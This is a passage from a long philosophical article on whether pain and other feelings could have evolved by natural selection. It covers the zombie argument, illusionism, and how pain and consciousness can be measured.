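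This wider sense is defensible, but it does not settle the dispute with epiphenomenalists. They can say the neurons that produce the pain also carry all the information the rest of the brain uses. Ukachoke replies that a pain with no influence on awareness could not be the pain people experience. Epiphenomenalists would deny this, because they think a brain state can produce an experience that has no effects of its own.

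Written instructions also influence a reader only through the physical pattern of the ink. If the information in pain is likewise a pattern of neural activity, Ukachoke's account is a form of physicalism. If the information is more than that pattern, and the extra part changes what the neurons do, closure may not hold. Ukachoke leaves the nature of pain open but considers it simplest to identify pain with its information and to treat information as physical.

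The account also leaves fewer effects of felt pain for natural selection to act on than one might expect. Ukachoke thinks that a person could in principle examine an injury, find its cause and plan to avoid another without feeling pain, as a robot might. Felt pain is clearly required only for effects that concern the feeling itself, such as remembering or describing it. These may help a person survive, but James gave a different reason for why burns hurt.

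### Kastrup's reversal

The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup uses much of the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Consciousness Cannot Have Evolved*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, he agrees that selection favours only what helps an animal survive. But he argues that materialists describe the world entirely in quantities, such as mass and charge, and hold that these are enough to explain everything that happens. Feelings are qualities, and knowing that red light oscillates about 4.3 × 10¹⁴ times a second does not tell someone what red looks like. So if materialism is true, feelings do nothing, and selection cannot have produced them. Kastrup infers that consciousness did not evolve but has always existed.

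In *Muddled philosopher* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), the biologist Jerry Coyne replied by pointing out that traits can also evolve by chance or as by-products, like the red of blood, which is the colour of haemoglobin. In small populations even harmful traits can become common. Coyne also denied that materialism requires everything to be measurable, since people know from observation, not measurement, that they have livers. He thought feelings might well be useful, because the pleasure of orgasm leads people to have sex and pain leads them to avoid injury.

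Kastrup (2020) answered in a deliberately insulting post that imitated Coyne's style. He thought something as remarkable as consciousness could not plausibly be a by-product, and that evolution would be impossible to test if it allowed useless traits of any complexity. He also said Coyne had misunderstood the point about quantities, which was about what a liver consists of, not how anyone detects it.

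Kastrup is right about the liver, but Coyne's reply about by-products is enough to block the conclusion that consciousness cannot have evolved. By-products do not make evolution untestable either, since biologists can check, for example, whether blood is red because of haemoglobin. Coyne's examples of useful feelings are less effective because they assume that feelings have effects, which Kastrup says a materialist cannot claim.

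Kastrup's argument is weakest where it infers that something consists only of quantities because we can describe it in quantities. Most physicalists would say that a feeling and a pattern of brain activity are one thing that people know in two ways, so the feeling has whatever effects the brain activity has. Russellian monists would say that the quantities leave out the inner nature of matter. Kastrup needs to refute both views before he can conclude that feelings have no effects in a closed physical world.

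Kastrup is an idealist, though Coyne took him for a panpsychist. Kastrup thinks everything is mental and that a brain is what someone's experiences look like to others. Even if consciousness has always existed, he still has to explain why animals' pains match their injuries so well, since that match presumably developed over time.

The table sets his view beside the others.

| View | Do feelings have effects? | Could selection favour feelings for those effects? | Are feelings physical? |
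|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interactionism | Yes | Yes, through the brain structures that produce them | No |
| Epiphenomenalism | Nothing physical | No, they could spread only as by-products or by chance | No |
| Overdetermination | Yes, but the brain would have had the same effects alone | Doubtful | No |
| Russellian monism | Yes, as the inner nature of physical causes | Yes | Disputed |
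| Kent's new laws | Yes | Yes, but the match between pain and harm remains unexplained | Depends on the definition |
| Lacalli's fields | Yes | Yes, but in the simplest pathway it does not matter how they feel | Yes |
| Ukachoke's information | Yes, without exerting forces | Possibly | Left open, but probably |
| Kastrup's idealism | Yes, on other mental processes | No, consciousness did not evolve | No, matter is how minds appear |

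## Does the argument answer the hard problem of consciousness?

James asked why burns hurt instead of feeling pleasant. The hard problem of consciousness is the more general question of why a burn, or any other physical process, feels like anything at all. If the selection argument succeeded, it would show that feelings do something useful. The philosopher David Chalmers, who named the hard problem, thinks this would not explain why feelings exist.

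### What pain does and why it hurts

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, contrasted the hard problem with easy problems, such as how the brain tells stimuli apart, focuses attention, controls behaviour and reports its own states. He expected these to take a century or two of difficult work, but called them easy because scientists know what a solution would look like. Each concerns an ability, and scientists explain an ability by finding the mechanism that produces it.

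Biologists explained genes by showing how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. It would have made no sense to object that they still hadn't explained how DNA could be a gene, because a gene is just whatever does those things. But if neuroscientists traced every step from a burn to the cry, the walk to the cold tap and the later avoidance of stoves, someone could understand all of it perfectly and still wonder why the burn hurts.

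In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers distinguishes the feeling of pain from the state that injuries tend to produce and that makes a creature recoil. People call both "pain" because they nearly always occur together, but Chalmers thinks that why a state plays this role and why it feels like something are "two entirely different questions".

Chalmers wrote in 1995 that experience might have an important role, but that explaining the role would not automatically explain the experience. He made this objection to a theory by Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who had linked consciousness to brain rhythms of 35 to 75 cycles a second. These rhythms might bind together the colour and shape of an object someone is looking at. Chalmers replied that this could explain binding, but not why anyone experiences the result. The same objection applies to the explanation that pain evolved because it helps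 animals learn to avoid fire.

### The zombie argument

A zombie, in philosophy, is an imagined being that is physically identical to a person but has no feelings. If it burns its hand, it cries out, runs to the tap and later says how much it hurt, but it never feels anything. Chalmers doesn't believe that zombies exist, and thinks the laws of nature probably rule them out. He uses them to argue against physicalism, as Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, sets out in four steps:

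1. Zombies are conceivable, meaning that the idea contains no contradiction, even on reflection.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible, in the sense that they could have existed in a universe with different laws.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

In a more exact version, P stands for all the microphysical truths about the universe and Q for any truth about feelings, such as that a certain person is in pain:

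P and not-Q is conceivable → P and not-Q is possible → physicalism is false

One missing or altered feeling is enough for this version. Physicalism is false if one person's headache could have felt slightly different in a physically identical universe.

*The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* describes the last of these moves, from what is possible to what our world is like, as relatively uncontroversial. If pain is nothing more than brain activity, then any universe with the same brain activity must contain the same pain. Chalmers, borrowing an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, writes that if zombies are possible, God would have had more work to do after creating the physical world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even the "bare possibility" of zombies would refute physicalism. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether zombies are conceivable,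 and whether that makes them possible.

We can apply this to evolution by imagining a whole world of zombies with the same physical history as ours. Every animal that died of an infected wound or jumped back from a fire here did the same there. For the animals living among thorns, the breeder's equation would give the same result in both worlds. But nothing hurts in the zombie world, so their threshold there would be the weakest stimulus that makes an animal flinch. Biologists could explain the flinching in the same terms in both worlds, but the zombie world would have no feelings to explain.

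Even if a zombie world is possible, feelings could still have effects in ours. If interactionists are right, a non-physical pain makes certain neurons fire. In the zombie world, those neurons would have to fire without the pain, either by luck or because the laws were different. The two worlds would then have matching physical histories with different causes. *Zombies explained* (2000), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, similarly argues that a theory can allow for unfeeling functional duplicates of people without implying epiphenomenalism.

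### Harnad's challenge

In *Turing Indistinguishability and the Blind Watchmaker*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2000) uses a similar thought experiment to challenge biologists. He asks them to name the advantage of doing something consciously, describe the mechanism that makes it possible, and then explain how the advantage would disappear if exactly the same mechanism did the same thing unconsciously.

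In one of Harnad's examples, an animal injures its leg. Some mechanism has to detect the damage, keep weight off the leg and store a memory of the danger so that the animal avoids whatever hurt it. Harnad sees no reason why this mechanism would work less well without feeling, even though pain seems useful for producing the same behavior. He calls natural selection the Blind Watchmaker, after a book by Dawkins, and writes that it is "no more a mind-reader than any of the rest of us". An observer cannot see whether a limping animal is in pain, and the number of young it raises depends only on its behavior and the condition of its body.

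Harnad considers the objection that animals benefit from recognising one another's moods, which might give feelings a social use. He answers that animals recognise moods from faces, postures and other cues. An animal could tell a real threat from a feigned one even if neither animal felt anything. He suspects that people look for a survival value in consciousness mainly because they feel that their conscious choices cause their actions.

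The weak point in Harnad's challenge is the phrase "exactly the same mechanism". If the hurt is part of the mechanism, removing it changes the mechanism. For comparison, the heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules. The same molecules could not move in the same way without the heat, so we can't imagine that case to argue that heat does not help a hot gas push a piston.

Harnad thinks it is "surely somehow true" that a mental state and a physical state are the same thing, although nobody can understand how. If so, the pain of an injured leg has whatever advantages the corresponding brain activity has. His argument then shows only that feelings have no adaptive function beyond that of the physical mechanism. This is still a problem for anyone who hopes to explain feelings by their usefulness, because a biologist can describe the whole advantage of resting the leg without mentioning that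 it hurts.

Harnad also doubts that a machine could do everything a person can do without having a mind. He suspects that such "mindless mechanisms are not among the empirical possibilities". His suspicion is consistent with his challenge, since feelings might always accompany these abilities without adding to them. But it is a guess, and he does not explain why the two would have to go together.

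### Two kinds of unfeeling creature

Harnad's imagined machine could be quite different inside from a person, so it is not a zombie in Chalmers's sense. Flanagan and Polger (1995) discuss both kinds of creature in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* and defend conscious inessentialism, the thesis that any intelligent activity people perform consciously could in principle occur without consciousness. In a note, they add that anyone who believes mental states are brain states must deny that two brains could be in exactly the same state while only one was conscious. Such a person can still accept that a creature with a different kind of brain could lack feelings.

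| | Physically identical zombie | Differently built unfeeling creature |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | The same as a person's in every detail | Different from a person's |
| Behaviour | The same as a person's | As similar as its brain allows |
| Could selection favour feeling creatures over it? | No, because their bodies and behaviour would be the same | Yes, if it survived or reproduced less well |
| What follows if it is possible? | Physicalism is false | Feeling is not the only way to produce the behaviour |

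Only a creature built differently from our ancestors could have competed with them. Flanagan and Polger wondered whether there were once "zombie hominids" that lost the struggle to survive, and if there weren't, why not. Dawkins's "competent zombies" are also best understood as creatures of this kind. Flanagan and Polger found no credible account of why feeling creatures would have won. For example, a male luna moth flies for miles towards the scent of a female, and they saw no reason why it would do better if it experienced the smell than if it merely detected it. But they stressed that even if intelligent life in general can do without consciousness, human intelligence may depend on it.

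Their paper was a reply to the philosopher Todd Moody, who had imagined a planet where people feel nothing. Moody thought these people could be identified because they would never invent words such as "dream" or "see". Flanagan and Polger answered that such people might notice their companions bumping into trees and start to call having one's eyes pointed in the right direction "seeing". They might also report stories their speech centres had produced during the night, and call those "dreams". They could even wonder whether anyone else was conscious.

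Flanagan and Polger conceded that this was extremely unlikely and claimed only that it was possible. Moody could therefore be right that differently built creatures without feelings would in practice talk differently from people. Selection could act on such a difference in behaviour. Chalmers's zombies could not differ from people in this way, because by definition they say whatever people say.

### Would a function for feelings refute zombies?

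Fitch and colleagues think that evolutionary research could undermine the zombie argument. They use the term "zombic hunch" for the intuition that a creature could behave exactly like a conscious one without feeling anything. They argue that this hunch is false if feelings have even one function that nothing else can perform. Their example is learning to avoid a place where something hurt. A creature that felt nothing might still yelp and pull away, but it would keep going back. Because it would behave differently from a conscious creature, it would not be a zombie.

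The argument works well against the possibility of unfeeling creatures that are built differently from us. If only feelings can support that kind of learning, then no unfeeling animal can learn in that way, and conscious inessentialism is false. But Chalmers imagined a zombie twin that he describes, in a passage quoted in a handout from the Oxford Philosophical Society, as "molecule for molecule identical to me" and as identical in how it functions. If Chalmers's brain changes after a burn so that he avoids the stove, his twin's brain changes in the same way, and the twin avoids the stove too.

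Fitch and colleagues could show that the twin is impossible only by assuming that painfulness is one of the brain's physical states. The twin would then have painfulness too, so it would not be a zombie. But that assumption is physicalism, which the zombie argument is supposed to refute. If painfulness is instead a non-physical cause, it could have a unique function in our world, and another world with different laws could still produce the same movements without it. So discovering a function for painfulness would not by itself refute the zombie argument.

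Fitch and colleagues acknowledge that zombie advocates could accuse them of begging the question. They reply that siding with these advocates is "throwing in the towel too soon", and they are willing to bet that science will eventually explain what now seems inexplicable. This is a sensible attitude for researchers, but it doesn't refute the zombie argument.

It is also easy to mistake a function of access to information for a function of feeling. In *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism*, Braddock reports the philosopher Ned Block's complaint that many arguments for the effects of feelings rely on evidence about access to information. Mikhalevich's objection to global workspace theory applies to these arguments too, since the information could be useful without being felt.

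Fitch and colleagues compare the mystery of consciousness to the mystery of life. People thought living things needed a divine spark or a vital force until biologists explained life as a complex set of physical processes. Dennett had used the same analogy, and Chalmers replied to him in 2002 that the two cases differ. Vitalists doubted that physical processes could produce growth, reproduction and the other things organisms do. Very few of them thought that explaining those would leave anything else to explain.

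Broad, for example, was a vitalist, but he thought that being alive simply meant behaving in certain ways, and he did not think this about being conscious. Chalmers therefore seems right about the history. The success of biology is thus weaker evidence than it first appears that consciousness can be explained, though this does not prove that consciousness will remain mysterious. Fitch and colleagues also point out that scientists came to understand concepts such as temperature and the gene properly only as their research progressed. The concept of pain might change too, though nobody has yet described a change that would remove the question of why pain hurts.

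### Conceivable but impossible

Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. People who know no chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen, even though such water is impossible. People may be able to conceive of a brain like theirs without pain only because the ordinary concept of pain does not include neurons. When David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, 37 per cent thought zombies were conceivable but impossible, 24 per cent thought they were possible, and 16 per cent thought they were inconceivable.

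Chalmers answers that people who try to conceive of water without hydrogen are imagining something possible, such as a world whose lakes contain a different clear liquid, and are wrong only in calling that liquid water. In the same way, a physicalist may object to how someone describes the zombie world, but if a world with our physics and no feelings is possible at all, physicalism is false.

Chalmers adds that someone who knew every physical fact could work out that the lakes contain water, because this follows from how the molecules are arranged and what they do. That person could not work out in the same way that a certain brain state hurts, so a physicalist has to treat the connection between the brain state and the pain as basic. In other sciences, Chalmers says, a basic connection of this kind is a law of nature that links two different things. He thinks physicalists who call it an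 identity instead are assuming the identity when they should argue for it.

Physicalists can respond that human judgements about what is possible are not reliable enough to support such a large conclusion. A false mathematical statement, for example, can seem possible until someone disproves it. Chalmers replies that people cannot tell which answer to an unsolved mathematical problem is right, whereas the zombie world seems clearly possible. His argument therefore depends heavily on how far anyone should trust that impression. Dennett (1995) scorned the idea of zombies in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, and believed that people who claim to imagine one have not done so in enough detail.

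Dennett's point is somewhat persuasive, since nobody pictures every neuron in a brain at work. But Chalmers can reply that more detail would only add mechanisms, and we could still ask why any of them was felt. Neither side has found a way to settle this. The zombie argument does not prove that feelings are non-physical, but research on what feelings do is unlikely to refute the argument.

Physicalists would still face the hard problem even if zombies were impossible. If it is a basic fact that pain is identical to a certain brain state, then, as Chalmers notes, scientists cannot explain pain the way they explained genes. Natural selection cannot explain why that brain state is painful, because the state has to be painful before selection can favour it for its painfulness.

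### What if feelings are an illusion?

The selection argument begins with the claim that feelings are real. Illusionists, such as Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish, deny this in the sense that matters for the hard problem. They accept that burnt people wince, complain and desperately want the burning to stop. But they deny that there is also a private quality of hurtfulness, which a complete account of the brain's workings would leave out. On their view, the brain misrepresents some of its own states as having such a quality. Frankish has proposed the neutral term "quasi-phenomenal properties" for the properties those states actually have.

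Frankish supports illusionism with an evolutionary argument, which Veit (2025) quotes and discusses in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*. Frankish argues that if something makes a causal difference, scientists can detect it by experiment and define it by what it does. A theory made up of such definitions would omit any irreducibly subjective property, so he concludes that "anything irreducibly subjective will slip the net of evolutionary explanation". He therefore gives up feelings as philosophers usually conceive of them and keeps the evolutionary explanation. Harnad had seen much the same difficulty, but he responded by accepting feelings and no longer trying to explain them by their usefulness.

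The choice may be less stark. Russellian monists believe that pain has a felt nature that its effects do not reveal. Even if they are right, biologists might identify pain by its effects, just as detectives can identify a burglar from footprints without learning everything about him. But Frankish is right that the biologists' theory would describe only the effects.

If illusionism is true, selection could still act on differences in how well brains register damage, how much priority they give it, and how terrible they represent it as being. These differences can all affect survival, and they are physical and measurable in principle. The later steps of the selection argument would then be easy to defend, but they would be about these physical states rather than the hurt as most people understand it.

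James's question would also become easier to answer. If representing a burn as terrible consists largely in treating it as something to escape, then an animal that represented burns as terrible could not generally seek them out. Analytic functionalists give much the same answer, and Chalmers thinks their view differs only in terminology from the denial that feelings exist.

Illusionists still have to explain why brains produce such a convincing illusion. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's related theory suggests a reason. As Fitch and colleagues summarise it, animals at first responded to stimuli with bodily reflexes. Later the responses became internal, and the brain used copies of its own commands to create a virtual version of them. Humphrey thinks this happened only in birds and mammals. He argues that these internal responses must matter to the animal, or it could ignore them. Unlike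 strict illusionists, Humphrey treats phenomenal consciousness as something that evolved and that blindsight patients lack. If he means that the experience is more than the brain's virtual response, he still has to explain why that response is felt.

The main objection to illusionism is that nothing seems more certain to people in agony than that they are in agony. Chalmers says the view "appears to deny the manifest". He allows that a scientific explanation of why people say they are in pain might remove one reason for believing in other people's feelings, but it would not remove anyone's reason for believing in their own. Illusionists reply that introspection is a brain process like any other and can be wrong.

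People make mistakes in introspection, but the one illusionists propose would be unusual. A straight stick can look bent in water because its appearance is separate from its shape. With agony, it is hard to see how seeming to feel it would differ from feeling it. Illusionists think this apparent lack of a difference is also part of the illusion. Evidence from evolution is unlikely to settle the disagreement, since both sides can accept the same account of how the brain and behaviour evolved.

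Veit shares many of Frankish's views but prefers to keep the word "feeling" and revise what philosophers mean by it, as physicists have done with "energy". He identifies pleasant and unpleasant feelings with the brain system that compares how good or bad things are and uses the result to control action. On his view, a feeling is what it is like to be such a system "from the inside". Frankish objects that something irreducibly subjective cannot be identical with something that is not. Veit answers that feelings are not irreducibly subjective, and that dualists have no right to define them that way.

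Veit also proposes an evolutionary theory in which consciousness arose around the start of the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, and helps animals cope with complicated lives. He points out that this theory is in principle compatible with physicalism, dualism and panpsychism. That helps biologists get on with their research, but it also means the theory could be entirely correct about when feelings evolved and what they do, and still leave the hard problem unsolved.

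The same is true of the selection argument. Selection can explain why many birds have hollow bones, given that hollow bones are lighter than solid ones, but physics explains why they are lighter. Selection may also explain why animals have the kind of brain activity that hurts, if the pain helps them survive. But it doesn't explain why that activity hurts at all, and nobody has yet found an explanation that most philosophers accept.

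## If feelings are physical, can they be measured?

The selection argument ends with the claim that feelings, being physical, are measurable in principle. Whether this is true depends on what measuring a feeling involves. People measured temperature for more than two centuries before physicists agreed on what heat is, so scientists may be able to measure pain without first solving the hard problem.

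### Recording, inferring and reading off

Suppose a woman with a burnt hand lies in a brain scanner. The scanner can record the physical basis of her pain, or at least the changes in blood flow that go with it. A researcher can infer from the recording that she is in pain, and perhaps how badly it hurts. The researcher might also hope to learn from it what the pain is like, so that someone who had never felt a burn would know how it feels.

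If physicalism is true and a scanner records the right brain activity, it has recorded the pain itself. But a researcher would not know this without first learning which brain activity is the pain. Similarly, ancient astronomers recorded the positions of the morning star and the evening star without knowing that both were Venus.

Not everything physical can be measured. Light now leaving the most distant galaxies will never reach Earth, and quantum theory implies that no measurement can fully reveal the unknown state of a single particle. These limits probably don't matter for pain, which seems to involve a great many neurons.

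Working out what a pain feels like from a recording is much harder than making the recording. One of the children in Pakistan who had never felt pain could learn to use a scanner, and might predict exactly when a volunteer would say "burning, about seven out of ten", without finding out what burning pain feels like. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) conclude that scientists can measure pure first-person experience only through reports, brain activity and similar evidence.

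Most research therefore aims to infer whether a feeling is present and how strong it is. In *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, the philosopher Matthias Michel prefers the term "detecting" consciousness to "measuring" it, because measurement applies to quantities and most experiments only establish whether someone was conscious of something. Pain researchers do use numerical ratings, but these may do little more than rank pains. A pain that someone rates at 8 is presumably worse than one rated at 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad.

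### Effects too small to find

Natural selection can act on differences far smaller than any realistic study could detect. So even if it could act on the effects of feelings, scientists might not be able to find those effects.

In a finite population, chance also makes gene variants more or less common. Biologists call this genetic drift, and it outweighs selection when a variant's advantage is below about 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size, roughly the number of animals that breed. If N is 10,000, this threshold is about 1/20,000, or 0.005 per cent.

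Imagine a mutation that makes injuries hurt slightly more and raises an animal's chance of surviving to breed from 50 to 50.05 per cent. This is a relative advantage of 0.1 per cent, 20 times the level at which drift dominates. Suppose a biologist wants to find the difference by counting survivors, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of success. The number of animals needed in each group is:

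(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5005 × 0.4995) ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 16 million

That is about 1,600 times the effective population. Selection can act on such a small difference because its effects accumulate. If the ratio of the new variant to the old one grows by 0.1 per cent in each generation, the new variant will go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 9,200 generations. Most new mutations with this advantage still disappear by chance while only a few animals carry them.

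Someone with 32 million animals could still find the effect, so it is measurable in principle. Behaviour may also be easier to study than survival. If the mutation increased the average time that animals guard a wound from 10 minutes to 12, and individual times had a standard deviation of 4 minutes, about 63 animals in each group would be enough. But as with the genes that affect people's sensitivity to pain, the mutation would change the nerves as well as any feeling. The biologist would learn that the animals guard their wounds longer, but would need some other way to find out whether the wounds hurt more.

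### When is a report evidence?

Researchers can ask people what they experience. Michel describes a typical vision experiment in which a square or a diamond flashes on a screen and another image quickly covers it. The volunteer presses one button to say which shape it was and another to say whether they saw it or guessed, and repeats this about two thousand times. Pain researchers heat a volunteer's arm and ask for a pain rating. To calibrate a brain measure, they look for brain activity that rises and falls with the ratings.

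The measure can then be no more trustworthy than the ratings, at least at first. In an earlier paper, *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, Michel uses the term "problem of coordination" for the question of how researchers know that a procedure measures what they intend it to measure. A pain rating is evidence of pain if the pain helped to cause it, as physicalists and interactionists believe. It could also be evidence if the same brain activity reliably caused both, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm without causing it. But nobody can check another person's ratings against that person's pain in the way that forecasters can check a barometer by waiting to see whether a storm arrives.

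Critics say epiphenomenalism makes reports of pain worthless. Chalmers answered in 1996 that people know their experiences by direct acquaintance, not through the experiences' effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an experience partly makes up the belief about it and also justifies that belief.

Chalmers's reply may explain how people in pain know that they are in pain, but it doesn't help an experimenter much. The experimenter observes only a spoken word or the press of a button, and a zombie would respond in the same way. To infer pain from that response, the experimenter needs a psychophysical law, and Pauen argued that epiphenomenalists have no way to establish one.

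Epiphenomenalists can also appeal to how children learn to talk. Adults say "burning" when a child touches something hot, and the child's brain links the word with the activity that the heat causes. As long as that activity always produces the same sensation, the child will keep using the word for that sensation. This is a good reason to expect each person to use the word consistently, but two people could still mean different feelings by it. A child who felt a tickle whenever other children felt a burn would learn to call the tickle "burning".

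If feelings affect what people say, as Ukachoke argues, reports have a firmer basis, but some would still be wrong. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, points out that averaging over many trials can deal with slips of the finger, but not with mistakes that people make every time. One person may report a "brief glimpse" where another would report "no experience", and people may misjudge their own experiences, especially those at the edge of attention.

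### How people learned to measure temperature

Scientists once had a similar problem with temperature. They could not observe it directly, so they inferred it from how much a liquid expanded. That required a rule linking expansion to temperature, but they could not test the rule without already knowing the temperature.

Thermometers filled with different liquids also gave different readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on a book by the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, compares thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read only 26.

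Scientists began with thermoscopes, instruments that showed whether something was getting warmer. As Michel explains, they trusted them because the readings usually agreed with what people felt, although everyone knew that feeling was unreliable. After one hand has been in warm water and the other in cold, lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. The water cannot be both, so the sensations must be misleading. A thermoscope does not have this fault, so scientists could reasonably trust it more than the sensations they had first used to check it.

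In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that instruments of the same type should at least agree with one another. But when an air thermometer read 350 °C, two mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass read 354 °C and 360.5 °C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees at temperatures up to about 340 °C, so Regnault chose air for high temperatures. Such agreement does not prove that an instrument is right, since two types could each be consistent and still disagree with each other.

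### Does the same method work for feelings?

Michel imagines a volunteer who has to press a button whenever a large, clear picture of a squirrel appears for three seconds. In such an easy case, pressing the button at the right times is good evidence that the volunteer consciously sees the squirrel. He thinks researchers can start from two modest principles: that people are more likely to be conscious of things they can detect well, and that they can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. Neither is always true, but researchers can use each to find cases where the other fails, as scientists did with thermoscopes and sensations of heat.

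Mckilliam agrees with Michel's conclusion but finds two places where the comparison fails. The two hands produce contradictory sensations of the same bucket of water, so at least one sensation must be wrong. If two volunteers rate the same heat at 3 and 7, both may be right, because it may hurt one of them more. The conflict between the two hands' sensations also gives reason to doubt each of them, whereas patients with blindsight consistently say that they see nothing. Their reports conflict with what they can do, and it isn't obvious which to believe.

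His solution is to look for the best explanation of all the evidence. If reports, behaviour and brain activity nearly always change together, they probably have a common cause, and researchers can then examine the exceptions one by one. His example is aphantasia, the condition of people who say they have no mental images. When most people imagine a green grid and then look at a red grid with one eye and a green grid with the other, they are more likely to see the green one first. People with aphantasia show almost no such effect. Their pupils don't respond to imagined brightness either, and frightening stories make them sweat less, although frightening pictures affect them normally.

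If someone claims to have vivid images but shows none of these effects, and nobody can find a fault in the experiments, Mckilliam thinks the person is probably mistaken. The opposite case is harder, because someone who shows all the effects but denies having images might be wrong or might have unconscious images. Mckilliam suggests looking for other differences in behaviour and the brain that would reveal a separate group of people with unconscious images. This seems reasonable, but it works only if conscious and unconscious imagery differ in some detectable way. An epiphenomenalist could accept such a difference, since the brain activity that produces a conscious image might differ from the activity that does not.

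### What current brain measures can do

The best-known brain measure of pain comes from Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*. They scanned 114 healthy people in four studies and found a pattern of brain activity that predicted how painful people found heat. In a new group of 33 people, the pattern correctly identified 93 per cent of the cases of painful heat and 93 per cent of the cases of harmless warmth. The response became weaker when volunteers received remifentanil, a strong painkiller.

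The measure was less good at separating physical pain from the pain of rejection, which the researchers produced by showing people photographs of former partners. In that test, its sensitivity was 85 per cent and its specificity 73 per cent. The volunteers could all say how they felt, but hospitals would most want such a measure for patients who cannot, and those patients cannot give ratings to check it against.

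The measure has also differed from people's own reports of their pain. Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018), in *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature*, combined scans of 603 people from 20 placebo studies. The placebos reduced pain ratings by about 0.66 standard deviations but the brain pattern by only 0.08. Some people may have reported less pain because they thought the researchers expected it, or placebos may really reduce pain by changing brain activity that the pattern leaves out. The scans alone can't show which explanation is right, which is the kind of conflict Mckilliam has in mind.

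A simpler approach is to look for activity in brain regions that usually respond to pain. Ukachoke traces the felt pain of a scald to coordinated processing in several of these regions, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which are together known as the pain matrix. But Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The "Pain Matrix" in Pain-Free Individuals*, found that these regions responded to normally painful stimuli in two people born unable to feel pain, much as they did in four healthy people. Activity in the pain matrix is therefore not enough to show that someone is in pain.

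Other measures assess whether a person is conscious at all. For the perturbational complexity index, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain, record the electrical response through the scalp, and calculate how far a computer can compress the recording. In deep sleep the response is usually either confined to a small area or much the same everywhere, so the recording compresses well, whereas the response in a conscious brain is too widespread and varied to compress well. The index runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for more complex responses.

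Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of Unresponsive Patients by an Independently Validated Index of Brain Complexity*, calibrated the index on 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. Some had been dreaming or under anaesthetics. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious cases from the unconscious ones without error. The researchers then tested patients with severe brain injuries, and the index was above the cut-off in 36 of the 38 who showed slight signs of consciousness and in 9 of the 43 who showed none.

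Those nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have been wrong about them. A different test can sometimes provide better evidence. Researchers ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and look for the brain activity that these instructions produce in healthy people. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) tested 353 patients with brain injuries. Of the 241 who did not visibly respond to commands, 60, or 25 per cent, showed this activity. Fitch and colleagues cite such patients as one reason medicine needs better accounts of what consciousness does.

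Passing the brain test is good evidence of consciousness, because the patient has to understand the request and keep following it for some time. But only 43 of the 112 patients who visibly responded to commands (38 per cent) passed, so failing it is poor evidence that someone is unconscious. Neither this test nor the complexity index measures pain, and a patient who cannot follow instructions might still be suffering.

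### Can experiments decide between theories?

A correct theory of consciousness could tell researchers what to measure. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which tested two leading theories. Supporters of both had agreed on the predictions in advance. Workspace theorists predicted that the front of the brain would respond both when an image appeared and when it vanished. Supporters of integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible.

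The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each and recorded their brain activity in three ways. Some areas at the back of the brain stayed active while an image was present, but without the lasting synchrony that integrated information theorists had predicted. The front of the brain contained some information about what people saw, but generally didn't show the second response that global workspace theorists had predicted when the image vanished. The results challenged both theories, though supporters of each could revise the details and keep the main idea. In June 2026, Ukachoke still listed both among several possible explanations of how processed signals become felt pain.

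In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2021) argue that tests of this kind have a more basic problem. Researchers compare the experience a theory predicts from brain data with the experience they infer from a report. If two systems give the same report but work so differently inside that the theory predicts incompatible experiences for them, researchers will infer the same experience for both, and it can match at most one of the predictions. Either the theory is wrong about at least one system or the inference from the report is wrong.

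For any artificial neural network with feedback loops, engineers can build another without loops that gives the same outputs. Integrated information theory implies that the network with loops has some consciousness and the other has none. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if reports and internal data can vary independently in this way, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. If the two are instead strictly dependent, as when a theory defines experience as whatever a system can report, the theory's predictions will match the reports whatever happens, so experiments cannot test it.

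One response is to trust only human reports, so that a computer printing "that hurts" would not count against a theory about people. Kleiner and Hoel reject this because it would mean that the behaviour of animals and machines carries no information about consciousness. They also suspect that experimenters could change some of the activity in a person's brain without changing the person's report. The first objection seems too strong, since researchers could give a machine's report much less weight than a person's without ignoring it. The second is more serious, because such experiments could count against a theory even if it covers only people.

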